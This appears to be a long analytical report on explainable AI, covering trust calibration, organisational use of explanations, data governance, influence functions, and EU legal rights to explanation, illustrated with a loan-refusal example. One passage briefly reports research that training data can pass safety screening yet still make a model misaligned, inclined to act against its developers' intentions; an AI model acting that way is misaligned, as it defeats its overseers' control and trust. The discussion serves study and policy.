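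Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as far as its reliability warrants. If 80% of loan applicants with a score of 0.80 repay, a loan officer can use the score without knowing how the model produced it. But to foresee that the scores would become inaccurate when rents changed, the officer would have to know something about the model, that it uses postcode, and something about the world, that postcode is a proxy for job security.

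*Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) includes greater acceptance of AI systems among the purposes of explanation. Acceptance differs from calibrated trust, because a lender could increase acceptance by persuading its staff to rely more on a bad model. The paper also distinguishes the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", much as Freiesleben distinguishes the model from the phenomenon.

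The kind of explanation needed also varies within a single field. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) suggests that feature attribution may be enough to communicate a patient's risk, but that justifying a treatment requires a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. An emergency physician looks for causes that someone can change immediately, while specialists in preventive medicine are more concerned with lifestyle and genes.

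### Aims that conflict

In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the aims of explanation in engineering, deployment and governance. The engineering aims come from a 2018 survey published by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The deployment aims come from an overview of the XAI programme at DARPA, a US defence research agency, and the governance aims come from a policy briefing by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences.

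| Engineering | Deployment | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Check that results are justified | Explain the system's rationale | Give users confidence |
| Improve control | Describe strengths and weaknesses | Protect against bias |
| Improve performance | Help users predict its behaviour | Follow regulations and policies |
| Discover new information | Help people and machines cooperate | Preserve people's agency |

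With only one document per area, the comparison illustrates the differences better than it measures them. People in all three areas want assurance that a system does its job. Beyond that, Newman finds that engineers treat a system as something they will keep changing, while users and regulators need it to stay stable enough to form expectations about it. If an explanation shows the lender's engineers that postcode counts for too much, they can retrain the model, but an applicant who has already moved house because of the same explanation will then have wasted her money.

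The areas also differ in whose responses matter. Engineers use explanations to adjust the system, while in deployment the users' responses matter. Only the governance aims cover wider communities and people's agency.

The aims of explainable AI can conflict even within governance. In England, students learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam results partly according to their schools' past performance, which favoured rich schools. They understood the algorithm well enough to protest in the streets. Learning how it worked increased their agency but justifiably destroyed their confidence in the system.

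Openness is another source of conflict. Martens and colleagues point out that if a credit card company tells customers it flagged a payment for being exactly $500, fraudsters will learn to avoid round amounts. A bank may also want to hide some of the reasons for its decision. Suppose a woman would have received a loan if she had earned more, and also if she had been a man. Both statements are true of the model, so the bank can mention only her income and still claim to have explained its decision correctly.

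### How organisations use explanations

Newman argues that engineering aims win in practice, and draws on two studies of people who build AI products. For the larger one, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 of them were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. They hoped for help with debugging and with monitoring drift, for reasons to give customers, and for evidence to satisfy internal audits. The other 30 or so, from about 20 organisations, described how their organisations used explanations. (Newman's figures cover only this second group.)

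Feature attribution was the most common method, usually with Shapley values, and engineers were the most common audience. Bhatt and colleagues list a selection of eight deployments, in which the explanations went to engineers in five cases and to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. None went to the people the model was assessing. In the loan repayment deployment, the organisation judged explanations by completeness, meaning whether the scores add up. Exact Shapley values always pass this test, even when they mislead a user about the direction of an effect.

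Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to compute, and some explanations could leak private data. The explanations also often conflicted with the judgement of domain experts, which most organisations treated as the standard. This standard is risky because if a model relies on a spurious correlation, a faithful explanation of it should look strange to an expert, and an organisation that shows only explanations its experts find sensible will hide the problem. Engineers, however, did use such conflicts to find faults.

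Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanation than most. If even they seldom explained decisions to the people affected, others are unlikely to have done so more often.

In the other study, *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers at IBM, nearly all working on different products. To prompt discussion, they wrote questions that users might ask, in nine categories. Six concern the model's behaviour, such as "why", "why not" and "what if". The other three concern the training data, the output and the system's performance. Someone who asks how often the system makes mistakes, for example, needs a number, not a causal account. According to Newman, the designers said that existing XAI techniques mostly fell short of what users expected.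 They also had to weigh explanation against their company's other goals, such as protecting proprietary data.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a third interview study, found an aim missing from Newman's lists. Interpretability work often aimed to build trust between people within an organisation, as well as between people and models. For example, a data scientist might use feature scores to gain the risk department's trust, which is reasonable but doesn't help the applicant.

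All these interviews took place before chatbots came into wide use, and newer evidence is thin. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of 34 XAI systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which gave shallow explanations. Explanations in which the user and the system adapt to each other helped people most but were used least. They also cite Kuro, a system that was 90% accurate but reached only 10% user engagement because its developers had overlooked social factors. In 2026, Martens and colleagues were still calling for substantial fieldwork on what people need from explanations.

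### From an algorithm to trust

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, criticise a pattern of argument that they find throughout the XAI literature. A paper points out that a model lacks some capability, such as interpretability, then presents an algorithm that supposedly supplies it and says that the capability will lead to a goal, usually trust. But the capability seldom has a precise definition, so it is hard to check whether the algorithm supplies it. The paper also does not show that the capability leads to trust.

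Renftle and colleagues try to connect explanation to trust through justification. For example, a loan officer justifies a refusal by explaining the model, and the applicant, once convinced, trusts the model. However, the applicant may not be convinced. She might also trust the model without any explanation, because of its record or the reputation of the people who recommend it.

We can test both steps on SHAP and the applicant's trust. Renftle and colleagues quote a definition from Fleisher, by which a model is explainable to someone if the explanation puts that person in a position to understand why the system made its decision. If the applicant understands the decision, she should be able to say what a South postcode would have done. SHAP gives her postcode a score of −0.05, so she would probably guess that a South postcode would have raised her result to 0.85, when it would actually have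 raised it to 0.90. Since the threshold is 0.88, she would wrongly conclude that her postcode had made no difference to the decision. So SHAP's score is correct, but it doesn't make the model explainable to her.

Suppose the lender tells her that she would have scored 0.90 if she lived in South. She understands the refusal better, but she knows that her job is secure and that moving house wouldn't make her more likely to repay. She therefore has good reason to trust the lender's judgement of her less. The explanation achieves the goal of calibrated trust but not the goal of acceptance.

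The criticism doesn't apply to every paper. Renftle and colleagues themselves quote the paper that introduced LIME, which reported experiments where people did tasks such as choosing between models and deciding whether to trust a prediction.

Their own view of what XAI can do is rather narrow. They imagine Alice, who has seven questions, including why her spam filter caught a particular email, how the filter works and what spam is. They think current algorithms address only one of the seven, how the filter distinguishes spam from other email. Answering it means finding a simple function that approximates the filter and translating the filter's internal quantities into terms Alice knows. For instance, one of these quantities might closely track the word "money", but someone would have to check to find out. They treat counterfactual explanations as local approximations too, although such explanations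 report the model's actual outputs.

### How explanations affect decisions

Only experiments with people can show whether explanations lead to better decisions, but researchers have often skipped such experiments. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included user studies.

Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether explanations help people use a model's advice. Suppose a model recommends granting or refusing 100 loans and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, a loan officer follows 72 of the 80 right recommendations and overrules 8 of the 20 wrong ones, making 80 good decisions. With explanations, all the advice sounds more convincing, so the officer follows 78 of the right recommendations but overrules only 2 of the wrong ones, again making 80 good decisions. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the officer now accepts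 18 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 12. If the explanations helped the officer tell good advice from bad, the officer might follow 78 of the right recommendations and overrule 14 of the wrong ones, making 92 good decisions.

Much of the evidence that Afroogh and colleagues collect suggests that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. In studies of large language models, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In another experiment, participants took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content. When the system was wrong, participants did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. In other work, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones. Afroogh and colleagues give the direction of these effects but not their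 size.

In one study, 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased system, accompanied by explanations, lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations evidently didn't protect the clinicians from the bias, but the figure doesn't show that the explanations did harm, because bad advice lowers accuracy by itself. Isolating their effect requires comparing these clinicians with others who saw the same biased advice without explanations.

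Other experiments tested whether explanations help people understand a system or perform a task:

- Robbins describes a 2024 experiment in which people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning classified cases. Those who had SHAP explanations found them confusing and did no better than those without.
- Páez describes a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which people had to identify the factor that decided a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactual explanations helped with neither task. Rules helped people identify the factor but not predict new advice.
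- In a 2020 study that Páez also cites, heatmaps of the important parts of an image gave people very limited help in predicting how a network would classify new images.

An explanation can also make people reject good advice. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news claims in which 25% of the explanations written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave wrong reasons for correct labels. A reader who checked those reasons might have rejected a correct label.

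These results count against the idea that explanations automatically calibrate trust, but some explanations could still help. The experiments used different tasks and measures, and people might do better if the design made them think. For instance, a system could ask a loan officer why its recommendation might be wrong before accepting the officer's decision.

### Understanding as successful use

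Páez, who denies that XAI can provide scientific explanations, proposes "understandable AI" as the aim instead. On this view, people understand a system if they can use what they know about it, for example to predict what it would do in other circumstances, repair it, profit from it or game it. The test depends on the person, so a developer and a doctor may need to show different skills. Páez recommends simplified substitutes for the model, such as short decision trees, which needn't be strictly true of the original as long as they are "true enough" for the user's purpose.

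This proposal has the advantage that researchers can test it. They can give people a task, as van der Waa and colleagues did, instead of asking them whether they feel they understand a model. The proposal also explains why a method may suit an engineer but not an applicant.

However, people can succeed with a substitute that is wrong about the case in front of them. Suppose a decision tree that uses only income and debts agrees with the lender's model on 95 of every 100 applications. A loan officer who learns the tree can predict nearly all the model's decisions and seems to understand the model. But if the model refuses an applicant who is among the other five, the tree would have granted her loan, and the officer can't tell her why the model refused it. Páez could reply that the test should include questions about changes of postcode. The officer would then pass only by knowing what the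 score really depends on, and a substitute would have to be correct about that to count as "true enough" for those questions.

### Checking outputs instead

Robbins argues that if someone can check an output independently, an explanation of it has no ethical value. When a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor will order a biopsy, and the biopsy result matters far more than the features the model used. A chess program's moves can likewise be judged by whether they win games. An explanation may still teach a doctor or a chess player something, but they don't need it to use the output responsibly.

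A similar dispute exists in medicine. As Mattioli and Pelillo report, Alex London argues that doctors often rely on well-tested associations without knowing the causes, so accuracy should come before explanation. Critics such as Christian Herzog reply that trust also requires justification and accountability.

The biopsy example is weaker than it looks, because doctors mostly check positive results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, and a model flags 60 moles, including 45 of the cancerous ones. Biopsies of the flagged moles will reveal the 15 false alarms. Nobody will biopsy the other 940, so the five missed cancers will go unnoticed, at least for a while. Testing the model in advance on moles with known diagnoses would show how often it misses cancers, but not which patients' cancers it has missed.

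Lending has the same gap, since a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Robbins counts loan decisions among the outputs that nobody can verify. An explanation would seem most useful for these outputs, but Robbins denies that XAI can help there either. Complex models may combine inputs into stand-ins for race that people can't recognise or put into words. Robbins compares an XAI method to a translator whose work nobody can check because nobody else knows the language. Like Rudin, Robbins recommends avoiding black-box models where people need to know the reasons.

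No list of features can prove that a model is free of hidden stand-ins for race. But an engineer can check a claim about postcode by rerunning the model, so the comparison with translation goes too far. A modest explanation can also have ethical value. If a clerk typed North on the form of someone who lives in South, and that person learns that the postcode caused the refusal, they know which mistake to correct.

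### Beyond explainable AI

Afroogh and colleagues want to replace XAI for end users with a programme in four parts:

- Interactive AI, the main part, has qualified experts work with AI systems, check their outputs and certify their performance.
- AI epistemology asks when the output of an AI system counts as scientific knowledge.
- User-sensible AI adapts systems to particular groups, such as children or patients, usually with a professional in between.
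- Model-centred interpretability keeps the tools for analysing models, but for developers, and without claims about the world.

They compare this to medicine. Doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works, and patients rely on doctors and pharmacists who understand more than they do. They argue that having experts check the explanations instead would only give misinformation an expert's endorsement, because checking an unfaithful explanation doesn't make it faithful.

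They also argue that XAI is paradoxical. Like Rudin, they hold that a completely faithful substitute for a model would make XAI unnecessary. But if the substitute isn't faithful, someone needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on. This argument isn't convincing. A road map leaves out most of the landscape, but drivers don't need a second map to explain the first, because they can find out how far to trust it by using it. Engineers can likewise measure how often a substitute disagrees with the original. Like Rudin's argument, this one doesn't apply to explanations that don't use a second model.

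The programme would change less than its title suggests, because debugging by engineers, the main use that Bhatt and colleagues found, would continue under the name of model-centred interpretability. The change would mostly affect people like the applicant, who would rely on certified experts instead of receiving explanations.

The comparison with medicine is sound only if the certification is as demanding as a drug trial. A trial compares patients who take a drug with patients who don't, so it shows what the drug does even if nobody knows how the drug works. An equivalent trial for AI would compare the results of decisions made with and without the system. Checking the system's predictions against outcomes is a weaker test, because it can't show whether using the system leads to better results.

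The most serious objection is that a certificate describes a system's performance over many cases, while a person who contests a decision is concerned with only one. The lender's model could easily pass an accuracy test and still underrate the applicant, and she could not learn from any certificate that she was refused the loan because of her postcode.

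## What data governance can show about a model

Some questions about the refused loan concern the records of past borrowers rather than the model. The applicant might ask where the lender got the records, whether those borrowers had agreed to this use, and whether the records included enough people like her. Data governance is meant to settle these questions. It consists of the rules, roles and records that control how an organisation collects, checks, documents and uses data. A lender can answer the applicant's questions without knowing how its network computes a score, but the answers won't explain why she got 0.80.

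### Keeping track of the data

*Beyond Explainability*, by Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, is a practical guide for organisations that can't fully explain their models. It comes from Immuta, which sells data management software, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. The guide recommends assigning five roles. Data owners look after the data, data scientists build the models, and domain experts know the business problem. Validators, often data scientists from other projects, check the technical work, and governance staff check the legal risks.

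These people form three "lines of defence", an idea the guide takes from the US Federal Reserve's advice on banks' models. The first line builds and tests the model, the second reviews it, and the third audits it at least every six months. Each line has a checklist, and the first must say how someone could recreate the training data and whether the team could still reproduce the model as it was when the lender first used it. The third must know whether it has the authority to withdraw a model.

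The data need to be checked for completeness, accuracy, duplicates and age, among other things. A lender might find that a tenth of its records lack a figure for debts, or that a merger entered some borrowers twice. The lender also has to compare the records with the people it will score. If 40% of applicants live in North but only 5% of the records come from there, the scores for North will be less reliable, and an overall accuracy figure will barely show it. Repeating the comparison once the model is in use helps to detect drift.

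A datasheet puts this information in one document that accompanies the data set, like the sheets manufacturers supply with electronic components. It covers why someone created the data set, what it contains and leaves out, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. The lender's datasheet might record that the file covers 20,000 loans, that staff originally asked for postcodes to send letters, that nobody recorded job security, and that there are no outcomes for applicants the lender refused. Before anyone trained a model, a careful reader could guess from these entries that postcode might stand in for something missing.

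Governance also limits who may see the data and how long the organisation keeps them. Deleting old records protects the borrowers, but it also prevents anyone from reproducing the models trained on those records.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes much of this compulsory for "high-risk" systems. The current wording, with amendments from July 2026, is in the European Commission's *Article 10*. It covers the data for training, for validation (tuning a model and comparing versions of it) and for final testing. Whoever develops the system must have practices, suited to its purpose, that deal with:

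- design choices, and assumptions about what the data measure and represent;
- how the data were collected and where they came from, including the original purpose if they are personal data;
- preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating;
- whether enough suitable data are available;
- biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them;
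- gaps and shortcomings that prevent compliance, and how to address them.

The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible, given the purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used, and they must reflect the place and setting of that use. The Commission's summary of the article, which isn't legally binding, says that data must be free of errors. Hardly any large data set could meet that standard, so it is important that the law itself requires this only as far as possible.

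Under these rules, the lender would have to record that it originally collected postcodes to send letters. It would also have to check for biases with particular care if its model's outputs influence the data it later collects. This happens in lending because refused applicants leave no repayment records for the next model.

None of this binds the lender yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. It will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly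 afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption doesn't specify whether refitting a model to newer data counts as a significant change.

### A different question from explanation

In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt distinguishes interpretability, which concerns how a model works or produced an output, from transparency, which concerns how people designed, tested and governed it. Data governance mainly concerns transparency. It covers whether the data were fit and lawful to use, which an auditor can often determine from contracts, forms and samples of the data.

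Suppose an auditor discovers that 5,000 of the lender's records came from a broker that had no right to sell them. The lender has then used data unlawfully, whatever its model learned from them. Retraining the model without those records would not excuse the breach, even if the applicant still scored 0.80. She could also score 0.80 if every record were lawful, accurate and representative.

Some institutions use the word "explanation" more broadly. Mittelstadt reports that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute list six kinds of explanation, including one that covers the data behind a decision and another that covers the reasons for it. An account of the data might reveal a wrong postcode on an applicant's form. Someone would still have to correct the form and run the model again to learn whether the mistake affected the decision.

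That test depends on good records. Mittelstadt's third category, traceability, concerns the evidence people need to investigate a system's behaviour. Without that evidence, nobody can explain the behaviour afterwards.

### Face analysis and unbalanced data

Training data are a cause of the model in the interventionist sense, because a developer can change them, retrain the model and compare the results. The best-known case in which companies changed their data after a failure fits this description less neatly.

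*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types. Overall, the programs were right 87.9% to 93.7% of the time, but all three did worst on women with darker skin. Within seven months all three companies had released new versions, and a follow-up audit in August 2018 tested them on the same benchmark.

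| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Lowest error rate for any group, 2017 | Gap in 2017 (points) | Gap in 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% (lighter-skinned men) | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% (darker-skinned men) | 33.8 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% (lighter-skinned men) | 34.4 | 16.7 |

The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, but neither misclassified any of the lighter-skinned men. IBM tested its own new version and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17% in the follow-up. The rates differed because IBM counted only the cases in which its program was more than 99% confident.

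The companies' documentation didn't mention the training data, so the audit could not confirm the obvious explanation for the original gap, that the companies had trained their programs mostly on lighter-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru did find that 79.6% of the people in one public data set for testing such programs, and 86.2% in another, had lighter skin. They also considered whether poorer photographs from some of the African parliaments had caused the gap, but the pattern was the same in South Africa's photographs, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones. In the South African subset, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. They added that skin colour might not fully explain the gap, since it may go together with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

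The improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the data either. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*, the company expanded and revised its data sets, started collecting more diverse data and improved the classifier. The drop from 20.8 points to 1.5 is the joint effect of these changes, although Microsoft said that AI is only as good as the data used to train it. To meet Buijsman's reworded conditions for an intervention, Microsoft would have to retrain the old classifier on the new data with all its settings unchanged.

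Customers could have used a datasheet giving the share of darker-skinned women in the training data to judge whether to suspect a problem, but not to learn how large the errors were. The remedy also shows that two aims of data governance, better representation and consent, can conflict. IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs to get a more varied set of faces. The photographs' owners had licensed them for reuse but had no chance to agree to their use in face recognition.

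### Tracing an output to training examples

Researchers also want to know which individual examples led to an output. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one example, retraining the model and seeing how the output changes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the applicant's score came from just ten past borrowers in North, eight of whom repaid. Without one of the two defaulters, her score would have been 8/9, or about 0.89, and she would have got the loan.

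Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million rounds of training. Influence functions, which statisticians developed by about 1980, estimate the result from a single trained model. When training ends at the lowest average loss, the pulls of all the examples on the parameters balance. Removing an example z upsets the balance slightly, and the parameters move to restore it:

θ₋z − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

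Here θ stands for the fitted parameters, θ₋z for the parameters after retraining without z, and n for the number of examples. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) gives the rate at which the loss on z changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves. The flatter the loss, the further the parameters move. Multiplying by the gradient for a test case t gives the effect on that case:

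L(t, θ₋z) − L(t, θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

If the result is positive, removing z would make the prediction for t worse, so z helped.

In the example with ten borrowers, the only parameter is the repayment rate, θ = 0.80. With a loss of ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted, H is 1 and a defaulter's gradient is 0.80. The formula predicts that removing one defaulter raises the score by 0.80/10 = 0.08, to 0.88, which is close to the actual new score of 0.89.

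With 1,000 borrowers, 200 of whom defaulted, the formula is almost exact, but removing one defaulter raises the score by only 0.0008, so no single record accounts for the refusal. The lender would have to remove 59 defaulters to raise the score to 0.85. Adding up their separate influences gives an estimate of 63, because the formula ignores that each removal slightly increases the effect of the next.

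Koh and Liang tested influence functions on machine-learning models in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) points out that the formula assumes a strictly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss generally isn't strictly convex, and retraining may end at quite different parameters.

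Size is another obstacle, because the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to compute in full. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the main ways around this. Some methods approximate the Hessian or compress the gradients, others follow the model's path through training, and others retrain on random subsets of the data. Researchers test these methods by checking whether the scores predict the outputs of models retrained on other subsets, or whether the methods give the highest ranks to documents known to support a fact. The second test is less clearly causal, because removing any one of a thousand documents that state the same fact may change nothing.

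The evidence that influence estimates are accurate for language models is mixed. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats retraining from scratch as the true measure of influence but, because retraining takes so much computation, uses it only to check a score that takes less. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted training examples. A high score is best treated as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by retraining the model.

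Even a correct score needs interpreting. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that an example may score highly because of a feature that merely correlates with the one under study, and that earlier tests on language models' training data did not explicitly check for this. For example, the documents that most influenced a chatbot's cautious advice about debt might be cautious themselves, or might just be written in the style of a bank's letters. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) nevertheless considers explanation the distinctive use of attribution, partly because the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best to train it on next.

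### What the records leave out

Clean records of training data don't show what a model learned from it. Two equally accurate networks trained on the same loans can make different predictions for the same applicant, even though their datasheets would be identical. Screening the content of the data has a similar limit. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning inclined to act against its developers' intentions.

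Deleting a sensitive column doesn't remove the information in it. Suppose the lender deletes ethnicity before training, and that among people with the applicant's income and debts, 80% of an ethnic minority live in North, compared with 40% of everyone else. Since the model refuses these people in North and accepts them in South, it refuses 80% of the minority and 40% of the others. The lender can still truthfully state in the datasheet that it didn't use ethnicity. Burt and colleagues recommend examining a model's outputs for stand-ins such as zip codes, which means testing the model as well as reading its records.

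However, the lender needs to know people's ethnicity to measure this difference, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The EU's 2026 regulation lets companies process it to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must control and document access, keep other parties from accessing the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A lender that refuses to collect data on ethnicity may therefore protect its customers' privacy but fail to notice that it treats some of them worse.

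Data from the web are much harder to document than loan records. According to Legal 500, EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but a summary can't describe every document. One person checking a billion web pages for ten seconds each would need about 317 years without a break, so developers have to rely on automatic filters and samples, which easily miss rare material. If one page in 100,000 contains instructions for fraud, a billion pages include 10,000 such pages, but a random sample of 10,000 pages has about a 90% chance of containing none.

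## Accountability and legal duties to explain decisions

A lender may keep good records and know exactly why the applicant scored 0.80, yet be free to ignore her letters. Accountability concerns whether the lender has to answer her and what happens if it answers badly. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, a person or body entitled to an answer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, such as a fine or bad publicity.

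Here the actor is the lender, because a model can't justify itself or pay a fine. The lender's conduct includes more than one output, since it also chose to use postcodes, set the threshold at 0.85 and decided whether staff may overrule a score. The applicant can ask questions but can do little if she dislikes the answers, while a regulator or a court can do more. An accurate explanation of her score does not hold the lender to account if nobody can order it to do anything further.

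### Causes and reasons

An actor can answer "Why did you refuse her?" with causes, which made a difference to the outcome, or with reasons, which count in favour of the decision. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, calls an account "mere justification" if it explains why an act was permissible but leaves out how the act came about.

The lender can easily give a reason for refusing an applicant without identifying the cause of the refusal. Suppose again that a repaid loan earns it 3 and a default loses it 17. Of the people who match the applicant on the recorded inputs, 80% repay, so the average result of lending to them is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 17 = −1. That expected loss is a reason to refuse her, and it would be just as good a reason if the lender had taken the 80% from a printed table, but it doesn't show that her postcode caused the refusal.

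A decision can also have a cause that doesn't justify it. "A South postcode would have raised your score to 0.90" is true, but it doesn't show that the lender was right to take postcodes into account. If the law forbade the use of postcodes, the same statement would be evidence that the lender had broken the law. Similarly, if a memory fault lowers someone's score, the fault causes the refusal but doesn't justify it.

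A good reason given for a decision may also have played no part in it. Suppose a bug makes a lender's program refuse every applicant with a hyphenated surname, including a man with very large debts. The lender could defend the refusal by pointing to his debts, and might be right that he should not get a loan, but this would hide the bug from the next applicant with a hyphenated surname.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

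Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

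Credit scoring seemed to fall outside these rules because one company computes the score and another makes the decision. The scoring company could say that it had refused nobody, while the lender might not know how the score was calculated. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this problem in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The court held that an automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

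Lawyers also disagreed about whether "meaningful information" meant an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reports that an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), thought the phrase covered both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result. The CJEU ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled for CK, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it considered that she already had enough information.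 The company had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the assessment that led to the refusal.

The court that heard her next appeal consulted an expert, who thought that CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that share a value. To let her check all this, the expert would also have given her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that:

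- people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data;
- a complex formula doesn't satisfy this right, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible;
- the complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it;
- a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result;
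- if a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

The judgment therefore calls for only a modest causal account of the model. The Court had in mind a statement like "With a South postcode you would have scored 0.90 and received the loan." An engineer can produce it by running the model twice, without knowing how the network works inside or why people in North default more often. Giving the Shapley value of −0.05 for the applicant's postcode would be riskier, because it understates the effect of a South postcode. A complete list of the network's weights, which Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation, would fail the test.

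The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the calculation. If CK's real profile differed from the one based on equal weighting, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real one. But a person who suspects an explanation is false will often need a regulator or court to check it, and this can take years. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment on what the company had to explain to her.

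### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, if they significantly affect someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

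In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) note that the European Parliament added Article 86 of the AI Act late in the negotiations. The article covers credit scoring, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. Its main advantage over the GDPR is that it can apply even when a human made the decision. If a loan officer considers an applicant's score and then refuses her, Article 86 can apply even though Article 22 of the GDPR may not. Wendehorst and Dorffner acknowledge that the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for the new right. They argue that it must still cover any use of a system that could substantially influence a decision, since otherwise adding it would have achieved nothing.

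The wording does not clearly require a causal account of the model. The role of the system is a fact about the lender's procedure, for example that staff must refuse anyone who scores below 0.85. The main elements of the decision might be the applicant's score and the lender's policy. An applicant who learned only this could not tell that her postcode was the reason she was refused. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for a fuller explanation that enables people to recognise a violation of their rights. This means disclosing the specific data used, among other things.

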